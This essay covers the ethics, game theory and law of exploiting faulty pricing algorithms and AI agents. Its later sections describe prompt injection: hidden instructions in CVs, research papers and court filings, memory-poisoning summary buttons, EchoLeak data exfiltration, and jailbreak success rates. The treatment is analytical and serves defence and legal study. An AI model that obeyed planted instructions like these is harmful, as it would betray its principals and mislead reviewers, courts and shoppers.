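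In business, the main benefits of competition are lower costs and prices that reflect scarcity. Heath concludes that firms may bargain hard and undercut each other, but should not profit from market failures, such as pollution that harms others or buyers' ignorance of what they are getting. He also condemns "exploits", moves that the rules allow only because of an oversight or because nobody could enforce a ban. One of his examples is the electricity traders at Enron, who gamed the rules of California's power market. An internal legal review of one of their strategies found only a risk to the company's public image, since the strategy might have contributed to a power emergency in the state.

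A useful test for algorithm exploitation, based on Heath's view, is whether the exploiter profits by making prices more or less accurate. Suppose a robot reacts slowly to news and keeps offering a share at 100 kroner when it is worth 110. A trader who buys from it pushes the share's price towards the right level, which markets are supposed to reward. The day traders instead pushed the price away from its proper level and profited while it was wrong.

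The test is less helpful outside markets. Kane's jackpots did not distort any price, and Heath would have to condemn them for gaming the rules of video poker. The test is also hard to apply when one party knows more than the other. The trader in the slow-robot example knows something the robot's owner does not, and Heath counts profiting from unequal information among the main market failures. He would need to distinguish using knowledge that improves prices, which traders should be free to do, from merely exploiting a buyer's ignorance, as Hungarian manufacturers did when they coloured paprika with old lead paint. That distinction seems workable, but it is not in Heath's short list of rules.

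Heath admits his standards are so demanding that competition would probably keep any company from meeting them all any time soon. A trading firm might say it has to exploit faulty programs because its rivals do. In Heath's view, this pressure can excuse the firm, making it less blameworthy, but cannot justify the conduct. The same distinction applies to an employee whose job is to find weaknesses in other firms' software. MIT OpenCourseWare's class notes *Applbaum, "Professional Detachment"* raise the question of whether a justified profession justifies every act its rules recommend. On Heath's reasoning it does not, because the trader's role is valuable for improving prices and so cannot justify a trade that makes them worse.

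### Changing one feature at a time

People's reactions to these cases depend on several factors at once, such as the machine, the size of the victim and the exploiter's persistence. Thought experiments can separate these factors by changing one and keeping the rest the same.

Suppose Timber Hill had employed a slow-witted clerk instead of a robot, and he raised the price by one krone after every trade, however small, without ever wondering why he kept losing money. Trading against him in the same way seems crueller than trading against the robot. The clerk may lose his job or feel humiliated, and the traders are playing on the weakness of a human mind, which Rudinow counts as manipulation.

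Now suppose that the employer wrote the pricing rule, the clerk only applies it, and nobody will blame the clerk for the losses. Most of the cruelty disappears, but the employer loses just as much. The clerk was therefore a victim in addition to the employer. Replacing him with a robot spares him but does not make the traders' conduct any fairer to the employer. The intuition that a robot is a more acceptable target holds only because robots have no feelings to hurt.

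Suppose Timber Hill's managers had found the flaw early on, worked out that repairs would cost more than the traders were taking, and left the robot running. Their complaint would look very weak, because an owner who knowingly goes on displaying a bad price can hardly object when people accept it. Knowing about a loss is not always the same as accepting it, however. A farmer who sells eggs from an unattended stall, with a box for the money, knows that some people will take eggs without paying, and they still steal from him. But those people ignore the farmer's price, while the day traders paid the price that Timber Hill displayed.

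This intuition holds, with two limits. First, the managers' knowledge would make little difference if they had discovered the flaw that morning and could not switch the robot off until the evening. Second, Timber Hill could accept only its own losses, not those of other investors.

**A pensioner instead of a bank.** A pensioner sells her late husband's stamp collection through a faulty app that lowers the price by a tenth each time the same visitor returns to the page. A collector notices, returns ten times and buys the £2,000 collection for about £700. A bank selling old office furniture through the same app also loses £1,300 this way.

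Almost everyone will think the collector behaved worse than the furniture buyer. One reason is that the pensioner needs the money more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on exploitation accepts that it is plausibly worse to exploit the very poor, but adds that one rich person can also exploit another, for example by buying a yacht at an unfairly low price. Even if the pensioner were rich, the collector would still seem somewhat worse than the furniture buyer, because the bank could have had its staff test the app, while the pensioner probably had no idea that such a fault was possible.

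The intuition that exploiting the pensioner is worse than exploiting the bank is therefore sound, because the pensioner is more vulnerable and less responsible for the choice of software. But the common view that taking money from a bank wrongs nobody is mistaken. The differences between the two are of degree, and the bank's loss may eventually reach customers who are pensioners themselves.

Accepting an absurd price a thousand times looks like a scheme rather than luck, but it also usually takes more money than accepting it once. If one trade takes 5,000 kroner from a faulty program and a thousand trades take five kroner each, the total is the same, and it is no longer clear that the thousand trades are worse. They also give the owner more chances to notice the problem.

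The remaining part of the intuition concerns knowledge. Someone who profits from a fault once may not realise it is one, but by the tenth time they almost certainly do, and so they meet Ferguson's condition for exploitation. Someone who understood the fault from the start and took everything in one trade would be equally to blame.

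## How exploitable algorithms are, and what happens when AI agents bargain

Game theory offers a way to measure how much someone could gain by exploiting a program, which is a separate question from whether they should. The measure works best in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

A strategy is a complete plan for playing a game, which may include random choices. The best response to a strategy is whichever plan earns the most against it. Two players are in equilibrium when each is playing a best response to the other, so neither can do better by changing plans alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player gets the same average payoff in every equilibrium. That payoff is the baseline for exploitability, the most that a best-responding opponent can gain against a strategy compared with equilibrium play:

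E(x) = max over y of u(y, x) − v

Here x is the program's strategy, and y is any strategy open to the opponent. The opponent earns u(y, x) per round on average by playing y against x, and would earn v in equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

### A bot that plays too much rock

Suppose the loser of each round of rock-paper-scissors pays the winner 1. In equilibrium both players choose each move a third of the time, and both earn 0 on average. A badly written bot plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who sticks to one move earns the following per round:

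- Paper: 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25
- Rock: 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = 0
- Scissors: 0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = −0.25

The best response is to play paper every time, so the bot's exploitability is 0.25. But a player who always plays paper loses 1 a round to anyone who plays scissors, which makes the exploiter four times as exploitable as the bot.

Profit always carries some risk in this game, because the equilibrium strategy earns nothing against the bot. To earn more, a player has to favour some moves over others, and an opponent can then exploit that pattern. A cautious player can reduce the risk by accepting a smaller profit. Playing paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third earns about 0.17 a round, two-thirds of the maximum, and no opponent can win more than about 0.33 a round against it.

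The bots that the Peraire-Bueno brothers trapped were like the player who always plays paper, because they bought ahead of almost any purchase that looked profitable. Someone who buys a mispriced book once doesn't run the same risk of being exploited in turn, because a single purchase isn't a pattern that others can punish.

Exploitability measures the worst case, against an opponent who knows the strategy. It doesn't account for how hard the weakness is to find or the chance that the owner will notice. It is also little help in judging whether a program is worth running despite its losses.

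### Profiting from what an algorithm learns

A program that learns may be harder to exploit, but an opponent can also influence what it learns. A rock-paper-scissors bot that learned would play rock less often if it kept losing to paper. Judge Tønder thought it important that Timber Hill's robot could not learn from its losses.

Computer scientists often judge a learning algorithm by its regret, the difference between what it earned and what the best single action would have earned if played in every round. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, whatever the opponent does. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* how much an opponent can earn against such an algorithm.

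Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, calls an algorithm manipulable if some opponent can keep earning more than the Stackelberg value against it. The Stackelberg value is the most a player could earn by announcing a strategy, sticking to it and letting the other side choose its best response. Under a mild assumption about the game, an opponent can earn roughly this much against any no-regret algorithm by playing the same strategy until the algorithm has learned to respond.

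Deng and colleagues used a small game to prove that this is possible, shown here with a convenient number filled in. Each cell lists the opponent's payoff first, then the algorithm's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent wants to play Down while the algorithm plays Right, but announcing this would not work. If the opponent commits to playing Down more than half the time, the algorithm's best response is Middle, and the opponent loses 2 a round. If the opponent commits to Down half the time or less, no column gives the opponent an average above zero. The Stackelberg value, the most the opponent can get by committing to a strategy in advance, is therefore 0.

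Now suppose the algorithm always picks the action with the best total so far, and the game lasts 1,000 rounds:

1. The opponent plays Up for 500 rounds. Left builds up a total of 5 points, Right stays at 0 and Middle falls to −500. The algorithm plays Left, and the opponent earns nothing.
2. The opponent switches to Down. Left loses a point a round, so after about five rounds the algorithm moves to Right.
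3. Middle would now earn the algorithm a point every round, but it needs 500 rounds to make up its earlier losses. The algorithm stays with Right until the end, and the opponent collects 2 points a round.

The opponent finishes with about 990 points. The algorithm finishes with about zero, and no single action would have done better over the whole game, so it has no regret. Yet it would have earned about 500 points by switching to Middle halfway through.

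The same plan works against several popular no-regret algorithms, which choose at random but rarely pick an action whose past total is clearly behind. Researchers call these algorithms mean-based. Deng and colleagues also found three conditions, any one of which prevents an opponent from beating the Stackelberg value by a lasting margin:

- The two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, as in a zero-sum game.
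- The algorithm has only two actions to choose from.
- The algorithm has no swap regret, a stricter guarantee. It must do well separately on the rounds in which it played each action.

Hartline explains why the plan fails against an algorithm with the stricter guarantee, no swap regret. Such an algorithm starts a new record when it moves to Right, and Middle is ahead on that record almost immediately.

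Hartline attributes the original market version of this result to Braverman and colleagues (2018). In it, a seller facing a buyer who uses a mean-based algorithm can take everything the buyer would have gained from trading, which is more than an ordinary monopolist can get. This is deliberate exploitation, because the seller's early offers make sense only as preparation for the later ones. The offers are real, like the Norwegian day traders' small purchases, but they encourage a prediction that the seller intends to prove wrong.

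Finding the best strategy to commit to can be slow. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game where the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of actions against a mean-based algorithm, but much more slowly against one with no swap regret. So the best strategy can take longer to find against an algorithm that is easier to manipulate.

The results also change when there are more players. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learning algorithms in which the opponent earns less than the Stackelberg value. But having several learners does not reliably protect them. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers a marketplace whose owner faces many sellers, each using a pricing algorithm with no swap regret. The owner may still be able to manipulate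 the sellers as a group, because they randomise independently. Collina and colleagues designed algorithms that prevent this if every seller uses them. These algorithms have to compute an equilibrium in every round, which can be impractically slow. The researchers proved that no fast substitute exists for games in general unless equilibria are easy to compute.

### Steering a rival's prices

Many online shops use pricing programs that have stopped learning and only react. In *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023) simulated a firm that tries to exploit a rival that uses one. They took three pricing algorithms from earlier economics research, trained each against a copy of itself, and then stopped it from learning.

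The attacker knew nothing about the rival's program at the start. It varied its own price and recorded how the rival responded until it had mapped every combination of prices it could reach, which took at most 1,753 steps. It then searched the map for the repeating sequence of prices that earned it the most. In the table, prices run from 0 to 1 and the goods cost nothing to produce.

| How customers choose | Attacker's profit | Rival's profit | Profit of each firm when the attacker shares |
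|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone buys from the cheaper firm | 0.600 | 0 | 0.300 |
| As above, but fewer people buy as prices rise | 0.243 | 0 | 0.091 |
| Some people still buy from the dearer firm | 0.363 | 0.229 | 0.255 |

In the first two markets, the attacker led the rival to keep its price high and then undercut it. Rocher and colleagues illustrate the first market with a medicine that costs €1 to supply. The attacker sells it for €16 while the rival asks €21 and sells none.

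The attacker's profits depend on the rival not retraining its program. In the experiments, a rival that retrained recovered, and when the two sides kept taking turns to retrain and attack, profits slowly fell overall. An attacker may therefore prefer to steer the rival towards prices that are good for both firms, so that the rival's owner has little reason to change the program. In the medicine example, both firms charge €16, and the loss falls on patients, who would have paid €1 if the firms had priced at cost.

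Competition law may not cover an attacker who manipulates a rival's algorithm, because it usually requires an agreement and the attacker acts alone. Rocher and colleagues suggest that EU law might apply if the rival had found out about the manipulation.

These results come from simulations with steady demand and at most three firms. A real attacker would face noisier conditions but might not need long. Rocher and colleagues cite evidence that Uber changes prices every three to five minutes, and at five minutes a step, 1,753 steps would take about six days. Some real programs would need far less study. In 2011 two sellers' programs pushed the Amazon price of a book about flies to $23,698,655.93, because one of them always charged 1.270589 times the other's price. Anyone who spotted that rule could have steered that program to the highest price readers would pay.

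High prices can also arise without an attacker. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) models two sellers who choose pricing programs, quickly learn each other's rules and respond as profitably as they can. Some degree of collusion is inevitable in this model. A regulator would find it hard to tell from the prices alone whether one seller had steered the other.

### Stronger agents against weaker ones

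Language models bargain in words and follow no simple updating rule, so these theorems do not directly apply to them, and their weaknesses have to be found by experiment. Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026).

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain with one another over real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents had the retail price. The buyer's agent also had its own budget, and the seller's agent had the wholesale cost. The researchers estimated what a weak agent costs its principal by comparing 39 deals that every pairing had completed. They used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model, and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones.

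Buyers using a weak model against the strong one paid 1.1 to 2.1 per cent more than when both sides used the strong model, and sellers in the same position received 6.9 to 14.1 per cent less. The average deal was worth about $1.4 million, so expensive items such as property dominate these percentages, which may not apply to cheaper items such as headphones.

Most of this difference reflects ability. Nobody told the strong agent to look for flaws in the other side, and larger Qwen models also got better deals than smaller ones in both roles. But some of the losses came from buyers revealing their budgets. Buyers had instructions not to do this unless necessary, yet many did as soon as the seller asked. Sellers then raised their offers towards that figure, sometimes above the retail price, and the buyers accepted. A human salesperson who asks "what's your budget?" does much the same. The seller's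 agent was pursuing profit in general, so it probably didn't set out to exploit this weakness, although it did.

The models in that experiment are now old, but a newer Anthropic experiment with real goods and money also found a gap between stronger and weaker models. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a week-long market in which Claude agents traded for employees of the company's San Francisco office. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that agents for 69 employees completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and that those running on the stronger model, Opus, earned $2.68 more per item as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers. Rowe's *Anthropic Tested a Marketplace Where AI Agents Bought and Sold Real Things* identifies the models as Opus 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5.

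The average deal was worth about $22, so the gap was more than a tenth of the price. People with the weaker model did not clearly notice that they were doing worse. Again, the stronger agents did better because they were better at bargaining, not because their principals had found a flaw in Haiku and planned to exploit it.

### Weaknesses that a trader could exploit on purpose

Other experiments have found habits that someone could exploit, although nobody in those experiments did. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had players trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player valued the colours differently, so a good trade could benefit both sides. They compared 216 people with agents running on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with a purpose-built program that estimated how much the other players valued each colour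 and proposed whichever trade promised it the most.

In the middle version of the game, people achieved 59 per cent of the greatest possible joint gain and GPT-4o achieved 62 per cent. Across all versions, Gemini achieved 42 to 45 per cent and the purpose-built program 74 to 80 per cent. Although people and GPT-4o had similar totals, they behaved very differently. People tended to offer one chip for one, while the language models were more generous, sometimes offering five for one, and often proposed trades that would have left themselves worse off.

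This generosity did little harm in groups where everyone was equally generous. Qian and colleagues warn that a tougher opponent could exploit the language models. That is an inference, because they never mixed people, language models and the purpose-built program in one group, but it is a reasonable one, because the program habitually requested more chips than it gave.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger simulated market built at Microsoft. In one version, agents for 100 customers looked for meals or home repairs among 300 businesses that also used agents. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

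When the number of businesses in the search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 per cent with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

Selling agents seem to have a similar problem. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes leading models that fixate on the current bid instead of checking what other buyers would pay. A business that knew this could reply instantly with a mediocre offer and win sales it did not deserve. This tactic would not require saying anything false, so it would belong at step 1 or 2 of the four-step scale. Bansal and colleagues also tested fake credentials and planted instructions, which belong higher on the scale.

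### One weakness in many copies

Copies of one AI model share its flaws because they have the same internal settings. Suppose it costs $500 to discover a phrase that gets an extra $5 discount from a shop's agent. Nobody would bother for one shop, but if 1,000 shops use the same model, the phrase is worth $5,000. Each shop that adopts a popular model therefore makes its flaws slightly more rewarding to find, which also increases the risk to shops already using it.

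Hadfield and Koh (2025) write in *An Economy of AI Agents* that if millions of AI shoppers each make small, unrelated mistakes, the mistakes cancel out and prices still reflect what people want. Prices can stop doing so if the shoppers err in the same direction or someone manipulates them. An exploiter could then affect even people who shop for themselves.

Copies of the same model can behave differently because their principals give them different instructions. Qian and colleagues cite an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote the instructions for their own negotiating agents, and the results varied more than when people negotiated with each other. That variety may protect against a trick that depends on exact wording, but it is less likely to remove a deeper tendency such as accepting the first proposal, which Bansal and colleagues found even in models from competing companies.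 Sharing a model helps defenders in one way, because its developer can fix every copy with a single correction.

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

Economists who study law often ask which party could have avoided a loss at the lowest cost, an approach they associate with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. A rule that makes that party bear the loss gives it a reason to prevent it.

Rules against exploiting faulty programs would require traders to work out which attractive prices are faults and which are bargains, and honest traders would bear much of the cost. The rules would also work only on people who can be identified and sued. These problems complicate the case for targeting exploiters, who seem the obvious choice because leaving a faulty program alone costs them nothing.

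The owner's side of the comparison depends on the cost of repair. Suppose exploiters take £10,000 a year from a shop through its pricing program, and spend £3,000 worth of time and computing to do so. The £10,000 only moves from the shop to the exploiters, but the £3,000 is wasted because it produces nothing anyone wants.

- **Repair costs £2,000.** The owner should fix the program, since this costs less than the waste it ends. Letting exploiters keep their gains gives the owner a strong reason to do it.
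- **Repair costs £5,000.** The owner will still pay, to save £10,000, although the repair uses up more than the £3,000 it saves. A ban on exploitation would be better if enforcing it cost less than £3,000.
- **Repair costs £50,000.** The owner will leave the fault alone, and exploiters will go on taking money and wasting effort. The case for a ban is the same.

These figures leave out harm to other people. If exploitation also creates false prices, as Judge Tønder feared, a ban and a repair both become more attractive.

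Timber Hill fits the first case fairly well, since making its robot account for trade size probably would not have cost much. The traders Coscia spoofed had no similarly inexpensive fix, so stopping him cost less than having them protect themselves.

Principals can guard against some weaknesses in AI agents more easily than others. A principal can easily prevent the overpayments that Zhu and colleagues observed by setting the agent's budget at the retail price, since no buyer's agent exceeded such a budget in their tests. Smaller budgets also made the agents bargain harder. Individual shoppers can do much less about an agent's preference for the first proposal, but the marketplace could hold all proposals for a minute and deliver them together, and the model's developer could train the preference away.

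Exploitation improves weak systems only if the loss is visible enough to prompt a repair. John Kane's video poker winnings eventually did, but exploiters usually have a reason to keep the flaw from being fixed. Rocher and colleagues tested a version of their attack that kept the rival's profit within 0.04 of its earlier level. In two of the three markets, the attacker earned almost exactly as much as before, and the rival's owner would have seen little change in the accounts. Individual shoppers are even less likely to react. Someone whose agent overpays by $2.45 has nothing to compare the price with, so they have no reason to complain to the developer or switch to a better model.

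## Hidden instructions and other attacks on deployed AI agents

An AI agent that accepts the first offer it receives bargains badly but still follows its principal's instructions. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text that the agent mistakes for an instruction, so it follows the attacker's instructions instead.

*AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) distinguishes two forms of prompt injection. In a direct injection, the attacker types instructions into the AI system. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts them in a web page, email, CV or court document that someone else later asks an AI system to read. The indirect form matters more for algorithm exploitation, because a company's agent often reads text written by a counterparty who can rarely type into the agent directly.

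### Why a model can take text for an instruction

Well-written software keeps commands and data apart. If someone types a command into the "name" box of an online form, a properly built database stores it as a name. But the software around a language model joins the developer's rules, the user's request and any document the model is given into one sequence of text, which the model continues. Bush and Gray note that nothing reliably makes the model treat the document only as data.

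Developers mark where each part of the input begins and train the model to put their rules and the user's request ahead of anything in a document. Because the model learns this from examples, it usually complies but sometimes fails to. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never eliminate the problem. OpenAI admitted much the same that month, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

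People often want an agent to act on what it reads, so training a model to ignore every instruction in a document would not help. If a tenant tells an agent to deal with an email from the landlord, and the email asks for a meter reading, the agent should send it. If the same email also asks for the tenant's bank password, the agent should refuse that request. Both requests are in the same email, so the agent has to work out what its principal would want.

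The damage an injection can do depends on the agent's powers. Security researchers speak of a "lethal trifecta": access to sensitive data, exposure to outside content, and a way to send information out. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, had all three in 2025, when researchers disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak. A single malicious email could make the assistant silently send out a company's data.

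### How far defences have come

AI companies reported large improvements in 2026. Anthropic found that, in its safety tests for agents, its model Claude Opus 5 had improved most at resisting prompt injection. No attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios for agents that use a web browser. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent against the previous model, Opus 4.8.

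OpenAI's models resist direct attacks better than indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports this pattern for GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's October figures show it again for GPT-6 Sol. That model withstood 99.99 per cent of direct attacks and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

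The failure rate of 2.87 per cent is an average over many different attacks, and individual attacks may succeed much more or less often. Copies of a model share its flaws, so one attack may work on nearly every copy while another fails against all of them.

Attackers can also keep trying. VentureBeat compared three developers and found that only one had published how its results change as an attacker goes from one attempt to 200. In a test of a related weakness, the security company Promptfoo tried to get OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break its rules. The success rate rose from 4.3 per cent to 78.5 per cent when the testers could continue the conversation over several turns.

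*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of one attack repeated with small changes, so its size can give a false sense of security.

The program around a model may have weaknesses that tests of the model do not measure. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four attacks that researchers published within about ten days in July 2026. In one, the firm Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could fake a user's click and make Anthropic's browser assistant read the user's email. The assistant's software never checked whether the click was real, a flaw that would have remained even if the model had resisted every hidden instruction.

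In November 2026 PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reported successful attacks on the leading models of every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, but its result is compatible with the low average success rates that the laboratories report. The defences have made casual attacks much less likely to work, but it is still unsafe to give an agent both a bank account and unrestricted access to text written by strangers.

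### CVs, research papers and product pages

Job applicants were hiding white text in CVs long before language models, usually extra keywords for programs that counted them. Some now hide instructions telling the model to recommend them. *The New York Times* reported in October 2025 that the staffing company ManpowerGroup found hidden text in about 10 per cent of the CVs it scanned with AI. Greenhouse, which runs hiring software, said about 1 per cent of CVs contained such tricks.

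Employers who notice hidden text in a CV usually reject the applicant. Applicants can reasonably complain when employers let a program discard their CVs unread. But hidden text mainly harms other applicants, who lose a place on the shortlist and have no say in how the employer reads CVs.

In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* found hidden instructions in 17 research papers from 14 universities and other institutions in eight countries. Most were prompts for AI systems to review the paper favourably. Conferences and journals rely on other researchers to judge papers, and some of those reviewers paste the papers into a chatbot. A co-author at KAIST in South Korea called the practice inappropriate and said he would withdraw his paper. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended it as a check on lazy reviewers.

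The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in the field, treated requests for a good review as misconduct even where reviewers were not supposed to use AI. The organisers compared such a request to offering a bribe to a reviewer who is not allowed to accept one. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who blames only the reviewer, because both parties can be at fault. Blaming only the reviewer also overlooks the other authors competing for the same places, who have done nothing wrong.

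Companies have tried something similar on shoppers' assistants. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers described buttons on company websites that offered to summarise a page with AI but also told the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The researchers counted more than 50 such instructions from 31 companies. The harm is spread thinly over users who get biased advice for weeks afterwards and rivals who lose sales, so neither group is likely to discover it. Microsoft responded by improving the filters in its own assistant.

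An instruction to divert money is more serious than one to give a recommendation. In the simulated market that Bansal and colleagues built, planted instructions redirected all payments by agents running on some older models, including GPT-4o.

### A hidden message to a Connecticut court

Matthew Elliott, who represented himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group, used tiny white type to hide instructions to AI systems in a motion he filed in late July 2026. He asked the systems to agree with arguments that the court had already rejected, according to the legal blog Alston Privacy. Judge Walter Spader noticed odd white space on a printout and ordered Elliott to explain himself. Elliott then hid messages in more filings, including one on the morning of the hearing.

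Spader's order of 6 August 2026 in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* appears to be the first US decision to sanction someone for aiming a prompt injection at a court. Berman (2026) quotes it at length in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*. Spader called the conduct "a serious litigation abuse" and ended Elliott's right to file electronically. Elliott can continue his lawsuit but must now file on paper and in person, which Spader considered the narrowest measure that would reliably stop the conduct.

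Nobody lost anything, because the court does not use AI to review filings. Spader held that the attempt itself was wrong. He relied on the duty of candour and a court's inherent power to protect its own proceedings, because Connecticut's new rule on AI requires people to check an AI tool's output but does not cover tampering with its input.

He compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, in which one party speaks to the judge without the other side knowing. Like such a communication, the hidden text was unfair to the defendant, who could not respond to an argument it could not see. Elliott's conduct was worse in one respect, because a judge who receives a private letter knows about it and can disclose it, whereas Elliott meant his text to influence the court without the judge's knowledge.

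Elliott told Spader that he had been auditing the court's AI systems and that some of the later messages were jokes. In an email quoted in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026), he argued that the instruction could do no harm because either the court used no AI and nobody would ever find the text, or it did use AI and the text would reveal this. But an AI system that obeyed the instruction would have produced a summary in Elliott's favour, and the court might have trusted it without anyone learning that an audit had taken place.

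### The Brazilian response

A Brazilian labour court had punished a similar attempt three months earlier, on 12 May 2026. In *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Sagin calls it Brazil's first public precedent. Two lawyers in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, had hidden instructions for the court's AI to treat their filing lightly and not to challenge its documents. The court fined them 10 per cent of the amount in dispute, or about R$84,000 (US$16,000), and referred them to the bar.

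Lee and Wood (2026), in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, compare the two cases. Brazil's labour courts use an AI system called Galileu, which flagged the passage before the model processed it. In Connecticut the attack failed only because the court had no model to attack, and that protection will end when it adopts one. Their third example had neither protection. In December 2025, PromptArmor's researchers showed that text hidden in a document could make vLex's legal research assistant, Vincent, display a fake login page to the lawyer reading its answer. vLex fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

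A week before the Parauapebas ruling, CIJMG, a research centre of the Minas Gerais state courts, set out the penalties for hidden prompts in *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026). The paper classifies them as bad-faith litigation and, after a warning from the judge, as an affront to the dignity of justice, for which the judge can impose a fine. It treats the gravest cases as possible procedural fraud, the crime of artificially altering a place, thing or person to mislead a judge or expert. On this reading, the judge is the one deceived, so prosecutors need not show that a machine can be deceived. The state courts of Acre endorsed the guidance in July 2026 in CIJAC's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026).

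The centre tells judges never to let an AI tool weigh facts or decide the merits. It contradicts this advice by also offering them a model instruction under which the AI, on finding a hidden prompt, drafts a condemnation of the responsible party with the maximum fine. The AI would then be proposing a penalty for an attack on itself, possibly before the judge had given the required warning. A judge still has to approve the draft, but it would be safer for the AI only to report the hidden prompt.

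### Which laws a hidden instruction might break

Spader could punish Elliott because courts control their own proceedings. An employer, shopper or company that falls victim to prompt injection needs another legal ground. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act provides two possible grounds: unauthorised access and damage by transmission.

The claim of unauthorised access is weak against a job applicant who hides instructions in a CV. The employer invited people to upload CVs, and the applicant used only the upload page, so no gate was down in *Van Buren*'s terms. The claim is much stronger against someone whose email makes an office assistant hand over confidential files that the sender could not open directly. A court could reasonably compare this to tricking a caretaker into fetching papers from a locked office, where the caretaker's permission to enter does not extend to the trickster.

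The rule on damage covers anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation, even if they never enter the computer. Hidden text is certainly information, but damage is harder to establish. The Act defines it as impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. An instruction that makes an agent delete files meets this definition. One that moves a CV up a list probably doesn't, because the employer's system and data are intact and only one answer is wrong. The buttons that Microsoft found fall in between, since they were meant to change an assistant's stored memory.

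Fraud fits best when the attacker's real target is the agent's principal. A job applicant who can't speak Japanese but writes "fluent in Japanese" in white text has lied. A hidden instruction to recommend the applicant is harder to treat as fraud, because a command is neither true nor false. A prosecutor could argue that the applicant caused the AI system to give the recruiter a false assessment, or that anyone who submits a document implies that it contains only what a reader can see. Spader's order supports the second argument for court filings, because he thought their integrity depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". The case against Avraham Eisenberg failed partly because the judge refused to infer a promise from a button marked "borrow". But the argument has a better chance here, because people have much more settled expectations about CVs and court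 documents than about buttons on a lending platform.

A principal whose agent has overpaid may not need any of these theories. A seller who planted the instruction knows that the buyer did not expect the purchase. Article 8 of the UN's model law covers this situation, and the ordinary law of mistake would often give the same result.

Breach of terms is the easiest claim to prove, but only against someone who accepted the terms. Applicants, authors and online sellers usually have accepted them, and the platform can remove them without going to court. The owner of an independent website has typically promised nothing to the people whose agents visit it. Some people also owe special duties of candour. Bush and Gray argue, for example, that a US patent applicant who hid text to steer an examiner's software could end up with an unenforceable patent.

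Trade secret law may also apply when someone uses prompts to extract a company's secrets. In *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity Inc.*, filed in Massachusetts in June 2025, OpenEvidence alleged that its competitor had obtained trade secrets from its AI system this way. Bush and Gray think courts would probably treat the technique as an "improper means" of learning a secret, because it deceives the system into disclosing what its designers told it to withhold. It is doubtful that anyone can deceive such a system, but a means can be improper without deception. In *E.I. duPont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970), which Bush and Gray also cite, an appeals court found that photographing an unfinished chemical plant from the air was improper by the standards of commercial morality, although the photographers had not lied to anyone.

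A US court has also applied computer crime law to an agent that was doing what its users wanted. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped in customers' Amazon accounts. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction, finding that the agent probably had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court suspended the injunction later that month. If the judge's view prevails, a website owner can bar an agent under that law by telling its maker to keep out. *Van Buren* left open whether such a notice is enough.

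### When an agent attacks on its own initiative

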